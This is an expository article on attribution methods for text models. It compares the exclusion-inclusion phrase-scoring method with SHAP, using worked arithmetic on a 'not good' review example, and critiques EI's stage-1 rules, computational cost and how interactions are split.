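# Phrase-Level and Word-Level Attribution for Text Models: Exclusion-Inclusion Compared with SHAP

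## What does it mean to attribute a score to words or to phrases?

Attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score for how much it raised or lowered that output. When the input is a text, the parts can be words or whole phrases. Exclusion-inclusion (EI), which researchers at the US health-care company Optum introduced in 2020, scores a phrase by removing it, running the model again and recording the change in the output. SHAP, a far more widely used family of methods, usually scores single words by averaging each word's effect over many partly blanked-out versions of the text. EI's developers argued that phrase scores capture context that word scores miss.

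They also presented EI as the first phrase-level method for text regression, the task of predicting a number from a text, such as an essay's grade. In *RELISH*, Su and Lease (2026) sort the current ways of getting a number from a large language model into three families: prompting the model to write the number, computing a best guess from the probabilities it assigns to different numbers, and training a small extra component to turn its internal representations into a number. A method that only changes the text and observes the output can be applied without knowing which of these is in use.

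*An Interpretable Deep Learning System for Automatically Scoring Request for Proposals* (Maji, Appe and colleagues, 2020) describes a scorer of this kind, built for a commercial purpose. Companies that want contracts under Medicaid, the US public health-insurance programme for people with low incomes, submit long written proposals, which evaluators score. The team collected 1,300 responses, averaging about 5,000 words, and trained networks to predict each score on a scale from 0 to 100. The best network's predictions were off by 7.4 points on average. A predicted score of 62 is of little use to someone writing the next proposal, who wants to know which passages earned points (the team calls these "enablers") and which lost them ("disablers").

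To find such passages, an analyst masks part of the text and runs the model again. Masking means deleting the words or replacing them with a zero index, a mask token or other text. The masked part may be one word or an n-gram, which is a run of n consecutive words. A text of N words contains N(N+1)/2 runs, including single words, so a five-word sentence has 15 and a 5,000-word proposal has about 12.5 million.

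Write S for the set of words left in place. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the words in S remain unmasked. The removal effect of a word or phrase P is the output on the full text minus the output with P masked:

removal effect of P = v(all words) − v(all words except P)

A positive removal effect means that P was holding the score up.

### Two words in a review

In this example, a regression model scores a short review from 0 (hostile) to 100 (glowing). Masking applies only to the words "not" and "good", and the rest of the review stays in place. The four outputs below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

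| Words left unmasked | Model's score |
|---|---|
| neither | 50 |
| "good" | 70 |
| "not" | 48 |
| "not" and "good" | 35 |

Adding "good" to the review raises the score by 20 points, from 50 to 70, when "not" is masked, but lowers it by 13, from 48 to 35, when "not" is present. Adding "not" lowers the score in both cases, by 2 points when "good" is masked and by 35 when it is present.

A single score per word is therefore a compromise. The effect of "good" is −13 in the review as written and +20 when "not" is masked, and the average, +3.5, is correct in neither context. The words' removal effects also don't add up to the phrase's removal effect. They are −13 for "good" and −35 for "not", a total of −48, but masking both words together moves the score only from 35 to 50, so the removal effect of "not good" is −15. The effects that the words have on their own, +20 and −2, add up to +18, which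 has the wrong sign. The words interact, meaning that part of their joint effect appears in neither separate effect.

A heat map that colours each word by its score leaves out such interactions. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) described the assumption behind evaluating these maps, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. They recorded this as common practice without endorsing it, and an interaction between just two words is enough to violate it.

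### Faithfulness and plausibility

The −13 next to "good" accurately measures how this model's output changes when the word is removed, though a reader may well suspect a bug. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They argue that human ratings can measure only plausibility, because anyone who could see directly whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

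Agreement with human judgment appears to be a poor measure of how faithfully an attribution reflects the model. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) compared attribution methods on small language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers. The methods included leave-one-out, which scores each word by the effect of removing it, and KernelSHAP, a standard way of estimating SHAP values. For one of the models, leave-one-out agreed slightly better with words that human annotators had highlighted (59% of its top-ranked words against 57%) and better with planted clinical warning signs in emergency-room notes (55% against 48%). But KernelSHAP did clearly better on tests that removed the top-ranked words and measured how far the model's confidence fell. The sample was modest, at 100 inputs per model, and the scores were for single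 words in classification tasks, so the result does not settle anything about phrases.

There is no settled way to measure faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of them, comprehensiveness, measures how much support the model's answer loses when the selected words are removed. Another, sufficiency, measures how much it loses when only those words are kept. Both assume that a higher output means more support for the answer being explained. This is true of a class probability, but it isn't obvious for a review score of 35. Shanklin and colleagues note that in regression, someone must first specify which changes count in the explanation's favour.

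### The choices inside a removal score

EI, leave-one-out and SHAP all remove words and measure how the model's output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, found that 26 existing methods work this way, and showed that three choices define each one: how to remove part of the input, which output to measure, and how to summarise the changes.

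Most models cannot run on an incomplete input, so a method that removes part of the input needs a way to handle the gap. Some methods fill it with zeros, others average the output over many plausible replacements, and a few train a separate model for every set of remaining parts.

An attribution score can measure the change in the prediction, in its error against the true answer, or in a rescaled version of either. Rescaling can matter a good deal. In an illustration from Delaunay, removing one of two redundant cues lowers the log-odds of a class from 4.5 to 2.8, a large loss of evidence, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Similarly, if a proposal scorer clips its output at 100, removing a strong passage might barely change a score near the top of the scale.

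The choice of summary can change even the sign of a score, as the two-word review shows. One rule in the framework removes a part from the full text and takes the difference in output, which gives "good" a score of −13. Another adds the part to a text with everything else masked, which gives +20. Both use the same model, masking and output. The Shapley value, the rule that SHAP uses, averages the effect of adding "good" over the orders in which the words could be added, which gives +3.5.

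| Method | How it removes a part | Output it watches | How it summarises | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | zero vector or deletion | prediction, or likelihood of the correct label | difference from the full text | word |
| EI | zero index | predicted score or class probability | percentage change; for regression, after masking words it judged unimportant | phrase, including single words |
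| SHAP | average over replacements; on text, often deletion or a mask token | prediction | Shapley value | word |

EI belongs beside occlusion, an image method that sets a region to zero and records the drop in the prediction, though EI is not among the 26 methods. In a longer version of the paper, *Explaining by Removing* (2020), Covert, Lundberg and Lee trace the shared idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case that has some factor with an otherwise identical case that lacks it. They also built more than 60 new methods by recombining the choices, which is good evidence that the choices are separable and that a removal rule or unit first used with one method can be used with another.

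### Leave-one-out and its history

The direct ancestor of EI is representation erasure. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased pieces of a network's input or internal state by setting them to zero, and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. For a single word:

importance = (value with the word − value without it) / value with the word

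The EI score has the same form as Li and colleagues' score, multiplied by 100, but it is computed from a different quantity. Their score requires the correct label, whereas EI's final score uses only the model's prediction.

On movie reviews, erasure picked out expected sentiment words, such as "masterpiece" and "dreadful". It also gave negative scores to words whose removal made the model more accurate. "Revelatory" scored −0.90 in a review that called a film flat but praised one performance in it. Li and colleagues interpreted these cases as errors of context, in which the model treated a positive word as a sign of positive sentiment even though the rest of the sentence pointed the other way.

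*Exclusion and Inclusion* (Maji, Bali and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced EI, credits the 2016 paper with leave-one-out but somewhat understates its scope by describing it as limited to single words and to classification. The 2016 paper lists phrases among the things one can erase. It also searches for the smallest set of words whose removal flips a model's decision, with a penalty that favours removing neighbouring words together, and applies this search to hotel reviews. One of its tasks was a regression, predicting how frequent a word is, though there the erased pieces were dimensions of the word's vector. The 2016 paper did not provide a signed score for each phrase in a text with a numerical grade.

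Leave-one-out is still used for much larger models. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) study it as a way to find which parts of a prompt shaped a language model's answer. Computing the scores directly takes one model run per token (a word or piece of a word), so a long prompt needs many runs. Their algorithm estimates all the scores with a number of runs that depends on the error the user will accept, not on the length of the prompt, provided the higher-order effects of masking shrink fast enough. It can also estimate the effect of deleting whole groups of tokens.

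### The claim about context

In the proposal-scoring paper, Maji and colleagues fault SHAP for focusing on single words and choose EI because "Phrases capture more context". By context they mean the neighbouring words inside the phrase. The paper on EI itself gives a different reason for trusting EI's scores, which is that EI measures each effect with the other words present. In that paper, the context is the rest of the text around the phrase.

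So a comparison between EI and ordinary SHAP changes two things at once: the unit that gets a score, and the rule for averaging over contexts. The review separates them. (EI would go on to express its figure as a percentage, and in regression it might first mask other words.)

| Unit | One context: the text as written | Many contexts, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Word | leave-one-out: "good" −13, "not" −35 | SHAP as usually applied: "good" +3.5, "not" −18.5 |
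| Phrase | EI: "not good" −15 | Shapley value of the phrase as one unit: "not good" −15 |

SHAP can score units other than words. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) reports Shapley values for whole sentences in classroom transcripts, where models rate the quality of teaching against a rubric. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) applies SHAP to measured properties of student writing, such as how much adjacent sentences overlap in vocabulary, instead of to pieces of text. The SHAP values in the second paper describe simpler models trained to imitate the essay scorer, so they are weaker evidence about the scorer itself.

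In the table, word-level removal already reflects the negation, since it gives "good" a negative score. Scoring the phrase as a unit gives "not good" a single figure, −15, which is the same under either averaging rule because the example has no other words to mask. The rules can differ only in a longer text, where another word changes how "not good" affects the score. In "not good but great fun", for instance, the effect of "not good" may depend on whether "great" is still present.

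## How does the exclusion-inclusion method work?

Exclusion-inclusion (EI) takes a trained model and a single text, and gives each phrase in the text a percentage. For a regression model, EI first masks the words that did not help the prediction. It then masks each phrase in the remaining text and records how much the output changes. For a classifier, EI runs only the second stage. To mask a word, EI replaces its index in the model's vocabulary with 0, the value that also pads short texts to a standard length.

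Maji and colleagues described the method in 2020, in both prose and pseudocode (an outline of the program). They published a seven-page version at an IEEE conference in December 2021. The 2020 prose and pseudocode conflict on stage 1, which can change the final scores a great deal.

### Stage 1: masking the unimportant words

According to the paper's prose, stage 1 runs the model with and without a phrase and compares each prediction with the true score, such as a human marker's grade. If the prediction is closer to the true score with the phrase included, the phrase is important. If it is closer with the phrase excluded, the phrase is unimportant, and zeros replace its words. Maji and colleagues allow the loss, or distance from the true score, to be either the absolute or the squared error. On a single text the choice makes no difference, because the prediction with the smaller absolute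 error also has the smaller squared error.

The idea comes from linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs:

ŷ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

The sign of a coefficient β gives the direction of an input's effect, and its size gives the strength. Before interpreting either, an analyst usually runs a t-test, which divides the coefficient by its standard error to check whether chance could easily have produced it. A standard error requires repeated observations, but Maji and colleagues point out that the same word almost never recurs at the same position in the training texts, which leaves a sample of about one for each word and position. They use the change in loss instead.

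The analogy with a t-test is loose, because a t-test assesses whether an effect would hold up across many observations, whereas the change in loss shows only whether a phrase moved one prediction towards one label. The method also sets no minimum size for the change, so a phrase counts as important if it cuts the error by a thousandth of a point and unimportant if it adds a thousandth.

Whether a phrase counts as important depends largely on whether the model scored the text too high or too low. Let e be the prediction minus the true score, and let Δ be the removal effect of a phrase. Masking the phrase changes the error from e to e − Δ. If the model scored the text too high, e is positive, and the phrase is unimportant whenever Δ lies between 0 and 2e. Suppose a proposal has a true score of 60 and the model predicts 70. Every phrase that raised the prediction by less than 20 points is unimportant,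 and every phrase that lowered it is important. If the model had predicted 50, the pattern would be reversed. Stage 1 therefore tends to discard the enablers of an overrated text and the disablers of an underrated one, although these phrases produced the error.

EI's explanation leaves out words whose removal improves the prediction. In the proposal-scoring paper, Maji and colleagues count these words as neither enablers nor disablers, whereas Li and colleagues used them as clues to the model's mistakes.

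The argument for skipping stage 1 on classifiers is rather weak. Maji and colleagues reason that a classifier outputs a probability, not a direct score, and that stage 2 already shows which phrases raise or lower that probability. But stage 2 does the same for a regression score. They also trained their classifier with a cross-entropy loss, which penalises a low probability for the correct class, so stage 1 could run on any labelled text.

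Stage 1 cannot be used without a label, because calculating the losses it compares requires a true score. Maji and colleagues expect the true output to be available most of the time. That is right for past proposals, but a company drafting its next one has no score yet, so EI goes straight to stage 2. The same proposal can therefore get different phrase scores before and after the evaluators grade it.

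### Where the prose and the pseudocode disagree

The pseudocode for stage 1 scans the text from left to right. At each starting word, it compares the loss when only that word is masked with the loss when the next word is masked too. If masking the second word raises the loss, the scan extends the run of masked words while the loss keeps rising, then labels the run unimportant. Otherwise, it extends the run while the loss keeps falling, then labels it important. The paper's prose description reverses these two labels.

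For example, a model might predict 58 for a review with a true score of 60. Masking "witty" lowers the prediction to 50, and masking "witty, moving" lowers it to 40, so the losses are 2, 10 and 20. Masking more words doesn't change the prediction. Under the paper's prose description, "witty, moving" is important because including it reduces the loss from 20 to 2, but under the pseudocode it is unimportant because masking the second word raises the loss from 10 to 20.

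The prose is probably what Maji and colleagues meant, because masking the phrases that made the prediction accurate would be a strange way to prepare for an explanation. They also claim that stage 1 never increases the loss, which is plausible only if it masks the phrases that made the prediction less accurate.

But swapping the two labels would not fix the pseudocode, which never compares anything with the loss on the full text. The model scores the review from the previous section 35 in full, 70 with "not" masked and 50 with both "not" and "good" masked. If the true score is 20, the losses are 15, 50 and 30. The prose rule labels "not good" important, because masking it raises the loss from 15 to 30. The pseudocode with swapped labels would label it unimportant, because the loss falls from 50 to 30 when "good" is masked as well as "not".

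The pseudocode also never advances the counter for the starting word, so the loop as printed never ends. Moving the counter to the next word or past the run just labelled would fix this, but the two fixes would sometimes give different labels. The shortest run the pseudocode can label has two words, so it never evaluates a single word separately.

In the proposal-scoring paper, Maji and colleagues restate the two stages but don't specify which change in loss makes a phrase unimportant. Anyone who applies EI to a regression model should therefore check which rule the software follows.

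### Does stage 1 always reduce the error?

Maji and colleagues write that the loss on the important words alone is "always" less than or equal to the loss on the full text. They report this as an observation, without proof or figures. It does not hold in general under the prose rule, because Stage 1 tests phrases one at a time but then masks all the unimportant ones together, and their joint effect can be quite different from their individual effects.

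Suppose a hostile review with a true score of 0 calls a film "awful" in its first sentence and "dreadful" in its last. The model's outputs are again invented:

| Words masked | Model's score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 10 |
| "awful" | 9 | 9 |
| "dreadful" | 9 | 9 |
| "awful" and "dreadful" | 20 | 20 |

When one of the words is masked, the other is still enough to mark the review as hostile. Masking either word alone lowers the loss from 10 to 9, so each counts as unimportant when tested separately. But if both are masked because of those results, the loss rises from 10 to 20.

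The claim can fail even when the words don't interact. Suppose the true score is 50, the model predicts 60, and two words each independently add 15 points. Masking either word lowers the prediction to 45 and cuts the loss from 10 to 5, but masking both lowers the prediction to 30 and raises the loss to 20.

A modified stage 1 could guarantee the claim by masking one phrase at a time and keeping each mask only if the loss on the already masked text did not rise. In the hostile review, it would mask whichever of the two words it tried first and leave the other unmasked, so the explanation would depend on the order of testing. It would also be slower, because each test would have to wait for the previous result.

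Even a fall in the loss is weak evidence that the masked words were unimportant to the model. Stage 1 chooses those words using the true score, which the model never had, so the selection itself should improve the fit somewhat.

### Stage 2: scoring each phrase

Stage 2 goes through every starting word and every end word, masks the span between them and computes:

EI score = 100 × (y_in − y_ex) / y_in

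Here y_in is the model's output with the phrase included, and y_ex is its output with the phrase masked. For a regression model that has been through stage 1, y_in is the output on the partly masked text from stage 1. For a classifier or an unlabelled text, y_in is the output on the full text.

In the "not good" review with a true score of 20, masking any of the three phrases raises the loss, so the prose version of stage 1 masks nothing and y_in is 35.

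| Phrase masked | y_ex | y_in − y_ex | EI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 70 | −35 | −100% |
| "good" | 48 | −13 | −37.1% |
| "not good" | 50 | −15 | −42.9% |

The −100% for "not" means that the score would rise by 100%, from 35 to 70, without "not". It's easy to misread this as "not" wiping out the whole score. On a scale that starts at 0, a positive EI score cannot exceed 100%, which it reaches when masking the phrase reduces the output to 0. Negative scores have no such limit. If masking a phrase raises the output from 10 to 90, the phrase gets −800%.

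The percentage is relative to the output, so it gives little information about the change in points unless the reader also knows the prediction. The word "good" lowers the prediction for this review by 13 points, which is 37.1% of 35 but would be only about 16% of 80.

The phrase "not good" has a score closer to zero than "not" does, even though it contains "not". Masking only "not" leaves a review that calls something "good", and the model's output is 70. Masking the whole phrase also removes the praise, and the output is 50. Separately, "not" contributes −2 points and "good" contributes +20, and their combination contributes another −33. The removal effect of "not" is therefore −2 − 33 = −35, and that of "not good" is −2 + 20 − 33 = −15. The removal effect of "good" also includes the −33 (20 − 33 = −13), so adding the two words' scores counts the interaction twice.

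Each of the three scores measures the effect of a different edit to the text. Deleting "not" gains 35 points, and deleting the whole phrase gains 15. EI returns both figures, but Maji and colleagues give no general rule for choosing which to display when phrases overlap.

For a classifier, EI uses the probability of a class instead of the score and computes a percentage for every class. Suppose masking a phrase lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.9 to 0.8 and raises the probability of "negative" from 0.1 to 0.2. The phrase then gets +11.1% for "positive" and −100% for "negative", although both probabilities change by 0.1.

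### How stage 1 can change the scores

The same review gets a different explanation if the true score is different. Suppose the true score is 50. The loss is then 15 on the full text, 20 without "not", 2 without "good" and 0 without either. Under the prose rule, "not" is important by itself, but "good" and the phrase "not good" are unimportant. The prose contains no rule for such a conflict between a word and a phrase that includes it.

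| Version of stage 1 | Words it masks | y_in | EI scores from stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, going by single words | "good" | 48 | "not" −4.2% |
| Prose, going by the longest phrase | "not" and "good" | 50 | none |
| Pseudocode, starting at "not" | none | 35 | "not" −100%, "good" −37.1%, "not good" −42.9% |

Every row uses the same model, text and label. Depending on the version, "not" has the strongest influence in the review, has almost none or gets no score.

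 In the top row its score shrinks to −4.2% because stage 1 has already masked "good", which leaves "not" with nothing to reverse.

### The cost of masking every phrase

Stage 2 needs one prediction for each of the n(n+1)/2 spans in a text of n words. For regression, Maji and colleagues double this figure to allow for stage 1, so a 20-word review with 210 spans needs 420 predictions. A 5,000-word proposal needs about 25 million, which would take nearly three days at 100 predictions a second. The longest responses in Maji and colleagues' proposal-scoring data have about 100,000 words and would each need about 10 billion predictions. These are upper limits, since the scan in the stage 1 pseudocode usually stops before the end of the text.

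Leave-one-out requires only one prediction per word, but even that can be too many for a large model. Liaw and colleagues list several existing shortcuts: reusing stored computations between runs, scoring large blocks before small ones, and running a model that takes less compute instead of the full one. Their own algorithm requires the model's gradients and a way to partially mask a token. It also handles only groups of tokens that do not overlap, whereas EI's phrases overlap heavily.

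Maji and colleagues speed up EI by batching. They copy the text into the rows of a matrix and mask a different phrase in each row, so that the model can process all the rows in one call. For two-word phrases in the text "not good but fun", the matrix has three rows:

| Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | but | fun |
| not | 0 | 0 | fun |
| not | good | 0 | 0 |

The matrix for phrases of g words has n − g + 1 rows and n columns. With one matrix for each phrase length, the method makes n calls per stage, or 2n for regression, so the 20-word review needs 40 calls instead of 420. For single words, the number of calls falls from O(n) to O(1), so it no longer grows with the length of the text. Maji and colleagues describe the time as falling in the same way, but the model still has to process every row, so batching saves time only as far as the hardware can work on the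 rows in parallel. For single words in a 5,000-word proposal, the matrix has 25 million entries, and Maji and colleagues acknowledge that matrices of this size slow the predictions down.

For long texts, exclusion-inclusion (EI) uses an early-stopping rule that reduces computation. EI masks a starting word and checks whether the output falls or rises. If it falls, EI keeps masking the next word for as long as each one lowers the output further. When masking another word raises the output, EI drops that word and reports the phrase before it as positive. To find negative phrases, EI extends the phrase while the output rises and stops when it falls.

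Suppose a model gives a proposal a score of 62. Masking "reduced" lowers the score to 60, masking "reduced emergency" lowers it to 57, and masking "reduced emergency visits" lowers it to 55. Masking the next word as well raises it to 56, so EI stops and reports "reduced emergency visits" with a score of 100 × (62 − 55) / 62, or about +11.3%. Maji and colleagues found that phrases generally grew to no more than about 10 words in 5,000-word texts. With phrases that short, stage 2 needs at most about 50,000 predictions instead of 12.5 million.

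Early stopping saves computation, but it prevents EI from scoring phrases whose effect does not grow steadily from left to right, such as "not good". Masking "not" raises the output from 35 to 70, so EI looks for a negative phrase. Masking "good" as well lowers the output to 50, so the search stops and EI reports "not" alone, at −100%. A search that starts at "good" extends only to the right, so it never reaches "not".

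## What does SHAP compute on text, and where do word interactions go?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the difference between a model's output on the full text and its output on a fully masked text among the words. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name. Each word's share is its Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. In game theory, the members are called players, and v(S) is what a group S can earn without the others. For text, the players are the words, and v(S) is the value function defined earlier.

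A word's Shapley value contains a share of every interaction the word takes part in. In "not good", half of the interaction between the two words goes into each word's score. A reader who sees only the two scores can't tell how much of either comes from the interaction.

### The average over orders

To compute a Shapley value directly, start with every word masked and unmask the words one at a time, recording how much the output changes at each step. Then do the same for every other order. A word's Shapley value is its average change. For word i in a text of n words:

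φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum is over every set S of words that excludes i, and |S| is the number of words in S. The fraction is the proportion of the n! orderings of the n words in which exactly the words in S come before i.

In the two-word review, the starting output is 50 and there are only two orders:

| Order of unmasking | Change from "not" | Change from "good" | Total |
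|---|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | 48 − 50 = −2 | 35 − 48 = −13 | −15 |
| "good", then "not" | 35 − 70 = −35 | 70 − 50 = +20 | −15 |
| Average | −18.5 | +3.5 | −15 |

This average includes the word's leave-one-out effect, which is the change the word makes when it is added last. In a 20-word review, a given word is last in one out of 20 orders, so its leave-one-out effect has a weight of 5%. Its effect with every other word masked has another 5%, and the remaining 90% comes from texts with some but not all of the other words masked. In a 5,000-word proposal, the leave-one-out effect has a weight of 0.02%.

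SHAP still takes substantial account of a word's neighbours in a long text. "Not" comes before "good" in half of all orders, however many other words there are, so half of the weight in the Shapley value of "good" falls on texts in which "not" is present.

### The axioms

Shapley values are popular largely because a short list of requirements, or axioms, leads to them and to nothing else:

- Efficiency: the scores of all the words add up to the output on the full text minus the output on the fully masked text.
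- Symmetry: two words that have the same effect in every context get the same score.
- Null player: a word that never changes the output gets zero.
- Linearity: if one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each word's score is the sum of its scores for those two models.

An example from Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, shows efficiency at work on a trained model. FinBERT, a language model for financial text, gives a sentence about a company reporting strong earnings for the quarter a sentiment score of about 0.94, on a scale from −1 to 1. Chen and Guo compared it with a neutral sentence that scored −0.04. The Shapley values were 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter". They add up to 0.98, which is the difference between the two sentences. (Chen and Guo scored "for this quarter" as a single unit, so nothing in the formula requires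 the players to be single words.)

Leave-one-out satisfies every axiom except efficiency. In the review, its scores add up to −48 instead of −15. EI's percentages also violate linearity, because EI divides each effect by the model's output.

Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a slightly different set of properties. They call efficiency "local accuracy" and add consistency, which requires that a word's score not fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before in every context. Chen and Guo prove a related result, that a word's Shapley value cannot be negative if adding the word never lowers the output, whatever other words are present. If the model meets this condition for "strong" in the earnings sentence, the word cannot get a negative score. The result doesn't apply to "good" in the review, which raises the output in one context and lowers it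 in the other.

*Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) argues that the axioms justify little, because they govern only how a method summarises the outputs v(S), and no summary can repair badly chosen outputs. If deleting "not" leaves a text so odd that the model's 70 means little, both word scores are unreliable too. The paper also points out that efficiency, the axiom it treats as essential, holds for many other rules. For example, putting all the weight on a single order, such as reading order, gives "not" −2 and "good" −13, which also add up to −15.

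This seems right to me as a point about uniqueness, but it

 leaves the Shapley value with an advantage over the reading-order rule. Reading order puts the whole interaction between the two words on whichever comes second, so the same negation would count against "good" in "not good" and against "not" in "good it was not". Averaging over all orders removes this dependence on position.

### How KernelSHAP estimates the values

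A 20-word review has 2²⁰, or about a million, masked versions, and the exact formula needs the model's output on all of them. KernelSHAP, the estimation method that Lundberg and Lee proposed for models of any kind, runs the model on a sample of masked versions and fits a simple additive formula to the outputs:

g(S) = φ₀ + the sum of φ(i) over the words i in S

Here φ₀ is the output on the fully masked text, and each φ(i) is a fixed number of points that word i adds whenever it is present. The fit minimises the squared gap between g(S) and v(S), with this weight on each masked version:

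w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

C(n, |S|) is the number of ways to choose |S| words out of n. The weight is infinite for the fully masked text and for the full text, which forces the formula to match the model exactly on both. Among the other versions, the weight is largest for those with almost all or almost none of their words masked. In a 20-word review, a version with one word unmasked has a weight of 0.05, nearly 50,000 times the weight of a version with ten words unmasked. But there are 184,756 ways to unmask ten words and only 20 ways to unmask one, so the ten-word versions together have about a fifth of the total weight of the one-word versions.

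With every masked version included, the fitted numbers are exactly the Shapley values. The two-word review is small enough to check by hand. The formula must give 50 with neither word and 35 with both, so φ(good) + φ(not) = −15. The two remaining versions have equal weight, and the fit minimises

(φ(good) − 20)² + (φ(not) + 2)²

which gives +3.5 and −18.5. The result is a compromise, and the gaps between the model and the formula show its cost:

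| Words left unmasked | Model's score | Additive formula | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| "good" | 70 | 53.5 | 16.5 |
| "not" | 48 | 31.5 | 16.5 |
| "not" and "good" | 35 | 35 | 0 |

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) builds on this view of Shapley values as the most faithful additive approximation to a model. The best approximation can still be poor, and here it is off by 16.5 points whenever exactly one of the two words is present.

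Sampling adds its own error. Suppose KernelSHAP sampled only the version with "good" unmasked. The fit would give "good" +20 and "not" −35. These scores still add up to −15 because the method imposes that total on any sample, so a correct sum doesn't show that the sample was large enough. An older approach unmasks the words in random orders and averages the change in the model's output from each word. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP reached similar accuracy with fewer runs of the model.

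### Splitting the output into dividends

The 16.5-point gaps come from the interaction between "not" and "good". To measure an interaction by itself, game theorists use the Harsanyi dividend, named after the economist John Harsanyi. The dividend d(T) is the part of the output that appears only when all the words in T are present. To calculate it, take v(T) and subtract the dividends of every smaller set inside T, including the empty set, whose dividend is the starting output:

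- d(good) = 70 − 50 = +20
- d(not) = 48 − 50 = −2
- d(not, good) = 35 − 50 − 20 + 2 = −33

Adding the dividends to the starting output gives the model's score: 50 + 20 − 2 − 33 = 35. For any model and any set S of unmasked words, the output v(S) is the sum of the dividends of all subsets of S.

The −33 comes from the negation, and without it the review would score 68. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) argue in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* that negation should appear this way, as an interaction between the negating word and the word it modifies, and that a network without such an interaction needs fixing. In a sentence about how fans of whodunits "won't be disappointed", they measured an interaction equal to 78% of the total change in a sentiment model's output.

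The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the words in its set:

φ(i) = the sum of d(T) / |T| over every set T that contains i

The reason is easiest to see from the orders. The dividend d(T) enters the output at the moment when the last word of T appears, and whichever word that is gets credit for all of it. Each word of T comes last equally often, so each collects the dividend in one order out of |T|. For the review:

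- "good": 20 + (−33 / 2) = +3.5
- "not": −2 + (−33 / 2) = −18.5

*Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) points out that the axioms lead to the same split. If a model outputs 1 when all the words in T are present and 0 otherwise, words outside T never affect the output, so the null-player axiom gives them zero. The words in T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores. Efficiency requires the scores to sum to 1, so each word in T gets 1/|T|. Any model's output is a weighted sum of such all-or-nothing models, with the dividends as weights, so linearity extends the result to the whole sum.

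Equal division is a convention. It doesn't mean that "good" caused half of the negation, and no further run of the model could show that a split of 10 and 23 is less accurate. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe a family of rules that divide the dividends in other proportions while still satisfying efficiency.

In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) gave a trained sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The output was about 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.54 for the fully masked sentence. With every other word masked, "but" lowered the score, so scoring words in isolation would give it a negative value. Its Shapley value was positive because "but" had strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable".

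### Three ways to score a phrase

Dividends also let us compare EI and SHAP on phrases. A phrase P has three natural scores: its removal effect, which EI turns into a percentage; the sum of its words' Shapley values; and its group Shapley value, which treats the phrase as a single player that is either fully present or fully masked. All three are weighted sums of dividends and differ only in the weights.

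Let T be a set of t words, q of which are in the phrase. If q is zero, none of the three scores counts d(T). Otherwise:

The removal effect counts d(T) in full, because masking P removes at least one word of T, and d(T) disappears when any word of T is missing. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) proves this for occlusion on images, and the same argument applies to a run of words.

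**The sum of word values** includes the fraction q/t of d(T), because each word of T receives d(T)/t and q of those words are in the phrase.

**Group Shapley value.** The phrase now enters as a single player. d(T) appears once the phrase and the t − q words of T outside it are all present, which makes t − q + 1 players. The phrase comes last among them in 1/(t − q + 1) of the orders, so it receives that fraction of d(T). Kępczyński and Skibski (2025) derive this weight and the previous one in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, and explain that merged players get only one share of the dividend between them.

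Take a dividend of 6 that needs three words, two of them in the phrase:

| Score for the phrase | Fraction of d(T) counted | Points from a dividend of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 1 | 6 |
| Sum of word Shapley values | q/t = 2/3 | 4 |
| Group Shapley value | 1/(t − q + 1) = 1/2 | 3 |

If every interaction that involves the phrase stays inside it, q equals t and all three fractions are 1. This is why every method gives "not good" a score of −15 in the two-word review. In such a case, a reader can get EI's phrase score by adding up the SHAP values of the words.

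The two Shapley scores agree with each other more often than either agrees with the removal effect. Both count half of an interaction between one word inside the phrase and one word outside it. They can differ only when an interaction involves at least two words inside the phrase and at least one outside, and the group value then always counts the smaller fraction. The removal effect differs from both whenever any interaction includes words both inside and outside the phrase.

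The SHAP values of a phrase's words already include the interaction between those words, so subtracting them from the phrase's group value cancels the interaction. For "not good" the subtraction gives −15 − (−15) = 0, although the interaction is −33. *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) instead computes each word's value with the phrase's other words masked. "Good" then has a value of +20 and "not" has −2, which sum to 18, so the interaction is −15 − 18 = −33. The paper's motivating example is "green hand", which means a novice, though neither word suggests that meaning on its own.

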